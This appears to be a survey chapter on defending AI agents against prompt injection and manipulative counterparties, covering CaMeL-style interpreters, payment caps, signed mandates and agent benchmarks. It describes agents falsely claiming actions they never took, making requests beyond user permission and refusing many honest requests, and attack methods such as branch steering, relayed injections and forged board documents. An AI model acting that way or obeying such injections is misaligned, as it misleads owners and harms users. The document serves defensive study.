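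Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to these defences. Researchers typically count a task as failed if a policy blocks an action, but let the undefended agent act without restriction. In practice, companies often require a person to approve an undefended agent's important actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore used OpenAI's o3-mini model to test how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish without human approval. They required the undefended agent to get approval for every important action.

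On that measure, the undefended agent finished 24.3% of the tasks. With labels and policies it finished 35.5%, because it no longer needed approval for actions that the policies showed to be safe. FIDES, a system similar to CaMeL, finished 50.1%. It also hides untrusted text in variables, but the planning model can choose to open a variable, after which the software treats the model's decisions as untrusted.

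Kolluri and colleagues' system, Prudentia, finished 59.1%, one of the best results for a defence with this kind of guarantee. It gives the planning model the policies so that the model can look for a plan that complies with them. It can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of text before opening it. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. By design, no attack can succeed in this experiment, but this assumes that a person asked to approve a harmful action would refuse.

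Prudentia's 59.1% and SecureClaw's 59 of 97 tasks do not show that the two systems perform equally well, because the tests used different setups and different rules about human approval.

### Agents that use a screen

CaMeL works best with tools with a clear meaning, such as "send email". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model must write the whole program without seeing the screen, so it has to allow for cookie banners, failed clicks and windows that may already be open. Its programs contained about 40 conditional branches on average, compared with about four on AgentDojo.

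On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. It improved the performance of some smaller models by up to 19%, perhaps because it gave them a more careful routine for checking the screen before acting.

The plan still prevents any injection from adding a new action, but this protects an agent less when it operates a screen. A plan might reasonably include the step "if there is a cookie banner, close it". An attacker can design an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner, and the agent will click on it and land on the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among steps that the plan already contains. Data-flow policies don't help much, since a click can do anything from closing a window to deleting a file. The remaining defences, such as asking another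 model to check the screen, again depend on judgement.

### When agents pass work to each other

Protecting each agent separately does not always protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which a coordinator could call a database agent and a messaging agent. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker, and hid an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

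The database agent and the coordinator both handled the hidden instruction as data and kept to their plans. But the coordinator then asked the messaging agent to send Julie the summary and included its text in the request. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its trusted user. Its planning model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

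Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If agents pass each other ordinary text and at least one of them can read untrusted data, some legitimate request will carry that data into another agent's instructions. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, separates each message into instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions.

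This was tested on a version of AgentDojo that divides each set of tools among several agents, with 949 attacks per model. Across five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. On the industrial maintenance tasks, the stricter rule reduced completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

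These tests used no data-flow policies, so the result of zero reflects control-flow integrity alone. Attacks on AgentDojo mostly try to make the agent do something outside the task, which a fixed plan prevents, so the results are weak evidence about attackers who only alter the data. GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without any defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. In a large public competition, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model they faced.

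### Meta's Rule of Two

Few companies will rebuild their agents around a special interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule based on the same idea of keeping sources away from sinks. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. If it needs all three, it should act only with a person's approval or some other reliable check.

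If an email assistant reads all incoming mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies, a spam email could make it forward private messages to a stranger. The developer can guard against this by restricting any one of these three abilities. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after the user approves the draft.

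The shop's refund agent also has all three, because it reads customers' messages, sees their orders and can trigger payments. It needs all of them to do its job. The permission check could serve as the reliable check that Meta requires if it covers everything the agent can do with the data, including what it writes in its replies.

Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. It says the rule reduces the most serious consequences of an injection but does not prevent lesser ones, such as false information in the agent's answer. Meta does not report how many tasks the rule stops agents from completing. That number will depend on which property the developer removes and how much the agent's work relied on it.

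A team of agents can break the rule even if each member follows it. Alhindi built a five-agent accounts team in which only one agent read suppliers' emails. That agent could not see the company's records or make payments, but it passed what it read to the other agents. In a test, an email from a supplier's usual address contained a real invoice and an instruction for any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank details. The instruction reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of them the coordinator changed the details. No money went to the attacker during the test, but the supplier's next payment would have gone to the wrong account.

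Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a simple program that extracted the invoice number, order number, total and supplier's name and discarded everything else. The note did not reach any agent in another 40 runs. This works for invoices because the team needs only a few fixed details, but it would not work for a complaint that an agent has to read to answer.

### OpenAI's Safe Url

An agent can leak information just by opening a web page. If an injection causes it to visit an address that contains the user's private details, the site's owner can read those details in the request. OpenAI uses a mechanism called Safe Url to guard against such leaks when an attack gets past ChatGPT's training.

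When Safe Url blocks a request instead of asking the user to confirm it, ChatGPT tells the agent to find another way to do the task. OpenAI also applies Safe Url to pages that its Atlas browser opens and to searches by its Deep Research tool. Small applications that the agent builds or uses run in a sandbox, a closed environment that checks for unexpected communication and asks for the user's consent.

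Safe Url applies a data-flow rule to only one kind of sink, outgoing requests. The agent can still read anything and change its plans freely, so Safe Url should interfere with far fewer tasks than CaMeL does, although OpenAI gives no figures for failed tasks or prevented leaks. Its protection is also narrower. It depends on recognising private information in an outgoing request, and it would not stop an injection that made the agent buy the wrong product or delete a file.

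## How caps, deposits and proof requirements protect a deal with a stranger

The shop can confirm from its records that a £60 refund already went through, but not whether a £15 mug arrived broken. For claims it can't check, the shop can protect itself through the terms it offers every customer, such as how much it pays without proof and who pays or delivers first.

### Caps per claim and per customer

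The shop refunds breakages under £20 without proof. That rule caps each refund but not the number of refunds, so a customer who reported a broken £15 mug every week could collect £780 a year. Suppose the shop also limits each customer to £40 a year, after which they must send the broken item back. If 100 malicious customers each take as much as they can, the most they can cost the shop in a year is

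100 × £40 = £4,000

This holds even if the agent believes every lie, and however many times each customer tries.

Small claims also need less screening. If wrongly refusing a claim costs £10 regardless of its size, refusal is justified when the chance of fraud is above 14% for a £60 claim and above 40% for a £15 claim.

A cap that is too low costs more than it saves. If the shop applied the £40 limit to missing refunds, an employee would have to review every £60 claim. At £2 each, reviewing 10,000 claims would cost £20,000, more than three times the £6,000 that 100 fraudsters could take.

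### One fraudster with many accounts

The £4,000 limit depends on each fraudster having only one account. In what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, one person uses many accounts. Someone with 100 accounts could take the whole £4,000, and 100 people with 20 accounts each could take £80,000.

The shop can restore the limit by capping its total payments for unproven breakages across all customers. If the cap is £5,000 a year, the shop can't lose more than that on these claims, however many accounts the fraudsters open. But they could use up the whole cap in January, and for the rest of the year honest customers would have to post back their broken mugs as proof. A monthly cap would shorten each disruption.

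The shop can also tie the £40 cap to something harder to get many of than an email address, such as a payment card, a delivery address or an identity document. It then has to work out whether two claims come from the same person, but not whether either claim is honest. If the shop also requires a paid order for each claim and refunds only the card used to pay, a fraudster can get free mugs but no extra cash.

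Identity is harder to establish when the counterparty is another agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that as agents begin to deal with strangers on the open internet, the available controls depend more on public infrastructure that no single organisation runs. They list standards for agent identity among the gaps.

Caps on outgoing payments have a similar weakness. Dakota, a payments company, lets its customers limit what an agent pays each recipient or set one shared budget. It warns that confusing the two is the most common way to authorise more than intended. With three recipients and a limit of $10,000 each, an agent can spend $30,000. Dakota therefore won't let a customer add a recipient unless there is also a ceiling on the total amount or number of payments.

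### Deposits and payment order

When strangers trade, whoever pays or delivers first may get nothing in return. A shop can protect itself by requiring payment before delivery, but an agent buying from an unknown seller would want delivery first.

The two sides can reduce the risk by splitting the deal. If a seller delivers a £1,000 order in ten equal parts and the buyer pays for each part on arrival, the most the buyer can keep without paying is one part, worth £100. Splitting adds delivery costs, though, and it doesn't work for goods that can't be divided, such as a sofa.

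A deposit gives a stranger something to lose. Suppose a cheat can gain £40 and the shop eventually discovers a quarter of frauds. The deposit has to be at least £160 (£40 / 0.25) to cancel the expected gain. Few honest customers would put down £160 to buy a £15 mug, and the shop would sometimes keep a deposit by mistake. Deposits are more practical for parties who trade often and can leave the money in place.

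Some payment systems for agents already cap losses. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes the Machine Payments Protocol, which the payments company Stripe developed with Tempo, a blockchain for payments. An agent can set money aside at the start of a session, then sign vouchers for small payments from that money as it uses a service. The amount set aside limits what the agent can lose.

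### Escrow

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. On Virtuals Protocol, a platform for AI agents, the buyer and seller agents sign an agreement and place the payment and the work in escrow. A separate evaluator agent then checks whether the work meets the terms, and the system either pays the seller or refunds the buyer.

In March 2026 developers proposed ERC-8183, a standard for similar transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. They cited more than $3 million in payments between agents on the Virtuals platform, made without escrow or verification. Mao and colleagues note that nobody has audited that figure.

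Escrow protects both sides from a partner who disappears, but an evaluator still has to decide whether the seller has delivered. Software can do this reliably when the terms are precise, such as when a file must pass a set of tests. If the buyer ordered "a good market report", the evaluator has to use judgement, and Mao and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the evaluator can control the outcome. But the evaluator still judges the work, which is usually easier to inspect than the seller's intentions.

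### Reversible steps and second channels

A principal can also leave time to undo a mistake. The shop might hold each refund for two days before sending it, so an employee who spots fraud can cancel the payment. The delay matters most for payments that nobody can reverse, such as most cryptocurrency transfers.

However, a buyer can also use the right to reverse a payment to cheat the seller. The shop's refund policy protects buyers from broken goods, but a fraudster can exploit it by claiming that an intact mug arrived broken.

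Before an unusual step, the principal can seek confirmation through a second channel. Suppose a thief has taken over a customer's account and wants a refund sent to a new card. The shop can text the phone number the customer gave when opening the account, and send the refund only if the customer confirms. A convincing message doesn't help the thief answer that text. In Alhindi's test, an email led a team of accounts agents to change a supplier's bank details. A call to the supplier's usual number could have exposed the fraud. The method fails if the attacker also controls the second channel, so the shop should never use a phone number supplied with the request.

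### Signed mandates

When an agent shops for someone, the merchant and the card company need to know what that person allowed. A mandate is a digitally signed record of this permission. The signature lets others check who approved the mandate and whether anyone has altered it since.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The user first approves two "open" mandates on a trusted screen that no language model controls. One mandate can specify the acceptable shoes and merchants, and the other limits the payment.

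When the agent finds a suitable offer, the merchant signs the order and the agent signs "closed" mandates for that purchase. The merchant compares the order with the first open mandate, and the company that supplies the payment details compares the payment with the second. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code to make these comparisons, so they work like the permission checks in the shop's payment software. If the user is present, they can approve the final order themselves instead.

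The mandates can include the following limits.

| Limit | What it fixes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | The size of one payment | The agent makes many payments |
| Budget | The total over repeated payments | The agent spends the budget badly |
| Recurrence | How often the agent may pay | Each payment is too large |
| Allowed merchants | Whom the agent may pay | An approved merchant overcharges |
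| Line items | Which products, and how many | The agent pays too much for the right product |

AP2's *Payment Mandate* explains that whoever checks a signed budget must keep a running total of earlier payments. The companies involved must also agree on units. The same page defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50. If one program writes 10050 to mean $100.50 and another reads it as $10,050, the limit becomes a hundred times higher.

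Mandates also allow a second channel for checking with the user. A merchant that isn't sure it can meet a vague request can require the user to return and confirm the purchase, and the card issuer can ask the user to verify a payment.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker, so the mandates are meant to limit the damage after an agent has been fooled. But the limits are optional. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) examined the two sample shopping agents that come with AP2 version 0.2. The agent for purchases that the user confirms in person set no limits, and the software treats an empty list of limits as satisfied. The agent for purchases made in the user's absence did limit the payees and the amount.

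A valid mandate can also cover a bad purchase. Louck and colleagues showed that text in a merchant's product description could steer an agent towards a more expensive item while the order still passed every check. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) likewise concludes that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted if someone manipulated the agent beforehand. If a merchant persuades the agent to buy a $95 pair of shoes when a $60 pair would have suited the user, the user loses $35 even though the purchase is within a $100 limit. A lower limit would reduce that loss, but the agent might then find nothing to buy.

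Other payment protocols use similar limits. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* describes a payment token for one merchant and one checkout session, with a maximum amount and an expiry date. It also requires at least one fraud-risk signal, so this protocol combines a limit with screening.

The industry has not settled on a common standard. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), which develops authentication standards, announced work on agent payments that draws on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. According to Louck and colleagues, Mastercard's system produces proof of what the user authorised, which helps settle disputes but doesn't prevent a bad purchase. EMVCo, which manages card payment specifications, has released a draft framework for comment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let the parties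 to a card payment see what the consumer had authorised.

### Bargaining with a misleading opponent

A mandate may cap the price an agent can pay, but the agent still has to negotiate below that cap with sellers who may mislead it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. The buyer's maximum price was always higher than the seller's minimum, so there was always a price that suited both.

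In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Five models each played against a copy of themselves, with 80 trials in each of four conditions: both agents knew the other's limit, neither did, only the buyer did, or only the seller did. Agents that didn't know the other's limit knew only the range it came from.

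GPT-5.2 read the transcripts and scored the agents' honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. When only one side was informed, the informed agents averaged 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents averaged 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity, slightly above the neutral score of 2. A second model gave somewhat different scores but ranked the experiments in almost the same order.

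On average, the uninformed side got between 58% and 70% of the available gain, and the informed side got between 28% and 42%. Game theory predicts that the informed side would do better.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this mainly to the opening offers. The uninformed agents held to their prior estimate and opened near the end of the range that favoured them. In about two-thirds of trials, that first offer was one the other side could not accept. The uninformed agents conceded later but still finished ahead. The informed agents made less extreme opening offers and conceded more, perhaps because they knew that a deal was possible.

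The misleading messages seem to have achieved little, since removing them from GPT-5.2's trials did not help the uninformed side. Without them, uninformed buyers lost about half of their advantage and uninformed sellers did about as well as before.

The result offers some support for fixed limits, because a fairly credulous agent can do well if it bases its offers on an estimate it had before the conversation began. But the setup favoured that strategy. The researchers gave the uninformed agents an accurate range, and these agents were unlikely to lose the deal by opening stubbornly, since at least 97.5% of trials ended in agreement. Each agent also faced a copy of itself, so the informed agents' softness may be specific to these models. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model that the researchers used for training, did not show the effect.

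The training experiment provides better evidence for limits. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its profit as a seller, which also made it less honest. An untrained buyer dealing with one of the trained sellers paid, on average, more than its own maximum. That maximum was only an instruction in the buyer's prompt. A permission check would have blocked every purchase above it.

### Reputation penalties

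Marketplaces can also make lying less profitable by lowering a seller's rating. The difficulty is that a marketplace often can't tell which claims are false. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, propose a penalty that depends only on complaints and the seller's current rating, r, which runs from 0 to 1. In each round, the seller's rating falls by

strength × (1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)

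before a small automatic recovery. If the complaint rate is below 7.5%, there is no penalty. That threshold is slightly above the rate at which satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so honest sellers should normally lose nothing. The middle term makes the penalty 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect rating as for one with a rating of zero. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each complaint about one is a sign of more lying.

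They tested the penalty in a simulated marketplace based on the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Four models from 2024 and 2025 wrote product listings for competing sellers. Each model saw only some of a product's true features and could invent others. Even when told to be honest, the models invented between 63% and 80% of the features they added. Language models acting as buyers chose a listing with invented features over an honest one at least 80% of the time.

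Honest sellers kept all their sales under the penalty, compared with 89% to 96% under the other penalties tested. This penalty also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models.

But the penalty alone barely changed how much the models lied. They lied less only when the researchers also added a note to the seller's prompt after its rating fell, telling it to reconsider what might have hurt its rating and sales. When the note stayed in the prompt, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A generic note added at the same points had almost no effect.

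This is a serious limitation because the marketplace controls the rating but not the seller's prompt. A seller might add such a note to protect its sales. If it doesn't, its agent will probably keep lying, and the penalty will protect buyers only by reducing that seller's sales.

The method also assumes that misled buyers complain much more often than satisfied ones, and that nearly honest sellers are common enough for the marketplace to estimate the normal complaint rate. A seller could lie just enough to stay below the threshold. Yang and colleagues estimate that this would cause harm of 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, rising to 0.125 if the rate of mistaken complaints rose from 5% to 20%. They did not test colluding sellers or a live marketplace.

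A rating also does little to protect against a stranger with no history, and it falls only after someone has been misled. If new sellers start with a good rating, a seller with a bad rating can start over with a new account, so the marketplace needs the same identity checks as a shop that caps refunds per customer.

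## How agents behaved in tests with manipulative counterparties

A test of an agent's defences can count how often someone fools the agent, how often that leads to harm, or both. If the agent can pay anyone, fooling it is enough to cause harm, and the test measures only its judgement. If software outside the model can block a payment, the test can separately count the harmful payments the agent attempts and those that go through. Most tests with manipulative counterparties measure only judgement, so they show how often an agent would need a limit but not how well the limit would work.

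### Scams aimed at personal assistants

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as personal assistants with access to their owner's money, messages and passwords. The benchmark has 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, set in simulated apps for purposes such as payments, travel and office work. In each task, GPT-5.4 poses as, for example, a relative or colleague and tries to get money or login details from the agent. The attacker can only send messages and can't change the agent's instructions or tamper with what the agent's tools return.

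The researchers wrote the attack plans by hand, with advice from anti-fraud specialists. Many plans start with a small, plausible expense and work up to larger ones. An attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorised payment or gives away sensitive information.

In Chinese, the attack success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In English, where the researchers did not test GPT-6, it ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. The ranking of the models also changed with the language. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 18.1% of the time in Chinese and 43.1% in English, while attacks on Gemini 3.1 succeeded 52.5% of the time in Chinese and 38.8% in English. A principal who tests an agent in one language therefore can't assume that it will resist attacks as well in another.

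The agents' standard instructions were to verify suspicious requests through independent channels before acting, but they rarely did. In the Chinese tasks, they checked an average of about 14.5% of verifiable claims, and no model reached 32%. GPT-6 checked only 13.8%, so He and colleagues think it resisted attacks more through general caution than through verification.

Agents also falsely claimed to have taken actions, such as calling the police. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims in the 160 Chinese tasks. An owner who read only the conversation might believe the agent had checked a story when it had not. A permission check in separate software avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the agent's account of its own actions.

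### When accomplices answer the phone

SEA has four difficulty levels. At levels 1 and 2, the attacker knows little about the user, and the agent can contact relatives who truthfully deny the attacker's story. At level 3, the attacker knows details such as recent payments and medical results, and nobody the agent contacts replies. At level 4, the attacker knows the same details, but accomplices reply and confirm the story.

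The success rate against Qwen3-8B was 72.5% at level 1 and 94.9% at level 4. Success rates rose sharply at level 3 across the models, and the further effect of the accomplices varied by model. He and colleagues conclude that access to a working verification channel is the main defence.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Level 3 also gives the attacker much more information and a longer plan of five to eight steps instead of one to three, so the sharp rise may have other causes. The agents also seldom checked anything, so losing a channel they could have used to check probably made little difference. Qwen3-8B usually lost even at level 1, where a phone call could have exposed the attacker.

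Checking a counterparty's story can do harm when the counterparty has accomplices. In one English conversation at level 4, a DeepSeek model checked the story through all five available channels. The accomplices confirmed it each time, and the model sent $6,550 in six payments.

A cap on total payments to one recipient would have reduced this loss without the agent having to detect the accomplices' deception. It would also address a problem He and colleagues found across models, that agents judged each request separately and did not notice the growing total. SEA had no such cap. One group of tasks gave the agent its own daily allowance, but at ¥100,000 it was far above the sums in the attack plans.

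### Safety instructions and honest requests

He and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, a Chinese model, with five extra safety rules in the prompt. For example, the rules told the agent to verify who was asking before any transfer and never to enter a password on an outside page. In Chinese, the rules cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, which is one task in 160.

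The rules were much less effective when the attacker's messages also contained a prompt injection. They lowered the success rate of these attacks from 68.8% to 45.0% in Chinese, but only from 72.5% to 70.6% in English.

These rules were not action constraints, because only the model's own judgement enforced them.

Injections could also hurt the attacker. In Chinese, they reduced the attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because the model recognised them and became more suspicious. Resistance to ordinary persuasion therefore does not reliably predict resistance to injections, so a principal needs to test both.

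An agent could also score well by refusing everyone. To check for this, He and colleagues wrote 40 honest requests in each language. In each request, a real contact asked for something reasonable and every verification channel confirmed it. The table gives the Chinese results. In the last row, "trained" means the researchers trained Qwen3-8B further against simulated attackers.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | With prompt injection | Honest requests completed | Completed after checking | Honest requests refused |
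|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety rules | 0.6% | 45.0% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 62.5% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 100% | 10.0% | 0% |
| GLM-5 with safety rules | 36.9% | 50.0% | 90.0% | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
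| Qwen3-8B, trained | 38.8% | 51.3% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 5.0% |

GPT-5.4 stopped 82% of the attacks but also failed to complete 72.5% of the honest requests. If we count every request it didn't carry out as flagged, a flag multiplies the odds that a request is malicious by only 1.1, which is no better than the 1.2 for the average human judge in lie-detection experiments. With the safety rules, GPT-5.4's figure rises to 1.4. GLM-5's figure with the same rules is 6.3, because it completed 90% of the honest requests, usually after checking them.

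The trained version of Qwen3-8B also became better at telling attacks from honest requests. The training rewarded it for resisting attacks, checking claims and carrying out legitimate requests. Attacks succeeded less than half as often after training, though more than a third still succeeded. The agent still completed 87.5% of the honest requests, so training can improve an agent's judgement without simply making it refuse more.

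Among models without extra rules, attackers succeeded least often against GPT-6, but the researchers did not test it on honest requests, so its result may partly reflect excessive refusal. The honest requests were also easier to accept than some real ones because they contained no urgency or emotional pressure. A relative with a real emergency would sound more like the attackers, so a cautious agent might refuse the relative more often.

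SEA measures an agent's judgement, including its decisions about when to check, but it does not test hard limits on what the agent can do. The simulated apps also left out safeguards such as multi-factor authentication and delayed payments. The success rates depend on the attacker's skill, so a criminal with better plans could succeed more often than the simulated attackers did. Against Qwen3-8B, the hand-written plans succeeded 84.3% of the time, while the best set written by a language model succeeded 31.3% of the time.

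### Identity, evidence and permission

Knowing who a counterparty is does not settle whether an agent should do what they ask. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) separates three questions: who is making the request, what evidence supports their claims, and whether the principal has allowed the action. In the refund example, the payment software identifies the customer by their login, checks their claims against the payment records, and uses the shop's rules to determine whether the refund is allowed.

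Boots tested these distinctions in 1,260 runs with Qwen3-4B, a very small open model. An agent prepared a short brief about an event or a shared resource, with help from other agents that researched, checked claims and handled publication. A manipulative agent then tried to get it to do something improper, such as releasing a brief the user had only allowed it to draft.

Citing an earlier promise had the clearest effect. In 60 pairs of runs, the agent agreed to prepare the brief and have its evidence reviewed, and the manipulative agent later proposed releasing the brief. In one run of each pair, the manipulative agent also cited the earlier agreement as a reason to go ahead. This raised the share of runs with an unauthorised request from 43.3% to 96.7%. The user's permission was the same in both runs, and the agent's final decisions about the facts were correct and properly supported.

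The size of the effect may depend on the wording of the comparison message. In place of the appeal, that message had a sentence asking the agent to review the proposal "on its merits", which may have discouraged some unauthorised requests. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase came from adding the appeal and how much from removing that sentence.

Claiming to be in authority made no difference in the Boots experiment, but the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect. In one test the agent never accepted unsupported facts, and in another it always requested an action the user had not approved, with or without the claim. The second result is a serious failure even though the claim of authority did not cause it.

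Boots then compared three ways of helping the agent resist an attack, with 80 attacks for each. The agent always knew the sender's verified identity. With that information alone, it made unauthorised requests in 47.5% of the attacks. When it could also see where the claims in each report came from, the rate rose to 76.25%, though the experiment does not show why. When it received the results of trusted evidence checks and was told to check both the evidence and the scope of its permission, the rate fell to 15.0%.

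The evidence-and-scope checks didn't visibly interfere with legitimate work. In 80 matching runs without an attack, the agent completed every task under all three arrangements, including 40 tasks that required an approved action. With so few runs, the results are still consistent with a drop of up to 4.6 percentage points in the completion rate. The experiment also can't show which part of the combined checks helped. All the violations in this comparison concerned permission, so the comparison provides no separate evidence that checking facts made the agent safer.

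This experiment measured both judgement and constraint, because software outside the model compared each requested action with the user's actual permission. The software blocked every unauthorised request, but that follows from how Boots built it, so the result can't show whether a company's own permission check would have gaps. The 15.0% is more informative because it measures how often the external check was still needed after the agent received help.

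Counting harmful requests is not enough to assess an agent. In one control group, the agent looked safer mainly because it wasn't doing the job. It made an unauthorised request in only 4 of 60 runs, but it never asked for the research and checks that the task required, and in 38 runs it marked unsupported claims as verified.

A companion study, *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), used the same model in networks of 12 agents. Once a misleading report had spread, the share of invalid decisions was 14.4% when a correction named only the original source and 8.1% when it named the later reports based on that source. Reminding the agents to recheck their permission did not help. The agents that coordinated the work made unauthorised requests in all 90 cases under every type of correction, and the external software again blocked them all.

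Both studies used one small model, two fictional tasks and a narrow set of messages, so their percentages do not predict how a stronger model would behave.

### A shopkeeper and its AI supervisor

People who improvise may find weaknesses that scripted attackers miss. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran small shops in the company's offices, where some employees tried to talk it into bad deals. The second phase used the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, with better tools and instructions, and losing weeks became rare.

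Anthropic counts required procedures among the changes that helped most. When a customer asked for a new product, the shopkeeper had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before replying. The model was instructed to do this, but software didn't enforce it. The procedure mainly addressed unrealistic quotes, so its success is only indirect evidence about defences against deception.

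Other changes limited what a dishonest customer could gain. The shopkeeper could send payment links and collect the money before ordering anything. It also had no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a person before making a purchase.

Anthropic added a second model as a "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The supervisor denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that the two agents used the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. The requests also came from the shopkeeper, so a customer who persuaded the shopkeeper had it arguing their case to the supervisor.

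Unlike a permission check, a supervisor of this kind can also be persuaded. In another incident, an employee convinced the shopkeeper, without evidence, that part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. The shopkeeper eventually announced that a human employee had been elected to the job, and the people running the project had to take back control.

The Wall Street Journal tried the system for three weeks in late 2025 in its newsroom, where nearly 70 journalists could message the shopkeeper. The first version, which used the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cut all its prices to zero after a journalist cited an invented company rule, and it was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

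The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and had the supervising model. The shopkeeper refused price cuts until a journalist presented forged documents in which the board suspended the supervisor's authority and stopped all sales for profit. The shopkeeper told the supervisor, which eventually accepted the decision, and everything became free again. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suggested that the long conversation history had made it harder for the shopkeeper to keep track of its goals. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions it offers to users.

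Separate software enforcing a minimum price would have stopped the agent from giving away its stock in response to the forged documents, much as the order system blocked the British chatbot's 80% discount.

Both trials mainly tested the agents' judgement, although the office shops had some limits on purchases. The trials can't show how much each change helped, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together, and its employees gradually tired of testing the shopkeeper. They also don't show how much ordinary customers would take, because the journalists were trying to break the system and had little to lose by lying to it.

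### From simulated markets to networks of agents

Microsoft's researchers first studied agents that shop for people, and later agents that deal with one another continuously. In their first test, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and chose an offer to pay for. Some businesses added fake credentials, invented reviews, warnings about rivals or prompt injections to their descriptions.

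Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and injections often diverted all their payments to the manipulative business. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics but was partly vulnerable to a strong injection.

Resisting manipulation did not make an agent good at choosing between offers. Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 always chose it in some conditions. Screening for intent can't correct this, because the business that replies first may be honest. Requiring the agent to collect several offers before it can pay might help, though the researchers did not test this.

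The experiment measured judgement in a market where neither side learned from earlier sales, so it can't show how well the same models would resist a seller who kept changing tactics. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) addressed part of this gap by generating about 30,000 unusual bargaining tactics from 2,500 Wikipedia articles. The tactics included invented treaties and imaginary technical limits on what the buyer could pay.

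In the test, a buyer and a seller bargained over coffee beans that were worth $4 each to the seller and $8 to the buyer. When GPT-5 played both sides for 1,000 rounds without the tactics, neither side ever accepted a deal worse than walking away. When the buyer used the tactics, the seller accepted such a deal in 0.5% of interactions with GPT-5, 0.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% with Qwen3-4B.

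Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training mostly covers tricks that work on people, which leaves models less prepared for arguments a person would dismiss as absurd. If so, a screen built from known scams will have the same gap. A permission check that rejected any price below $4 would have prevented all the seller's losses, however strange the argument.

The low rates for the stronger models are averages over many tactics. They don't show how often the most effective tactic would work if an attacker found it and used it repeatedly.

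Later benchmarks test whether agents get good outcomes for their principals, including when a deal stays within every limit. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* covers purchases and calendars. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) includes a test in which two assistants negotiate a meeting time for colleagues of equal rank. An assistant that gives in too easily could schedule the meeting over something important while still acting within its permission to arrange meetings.

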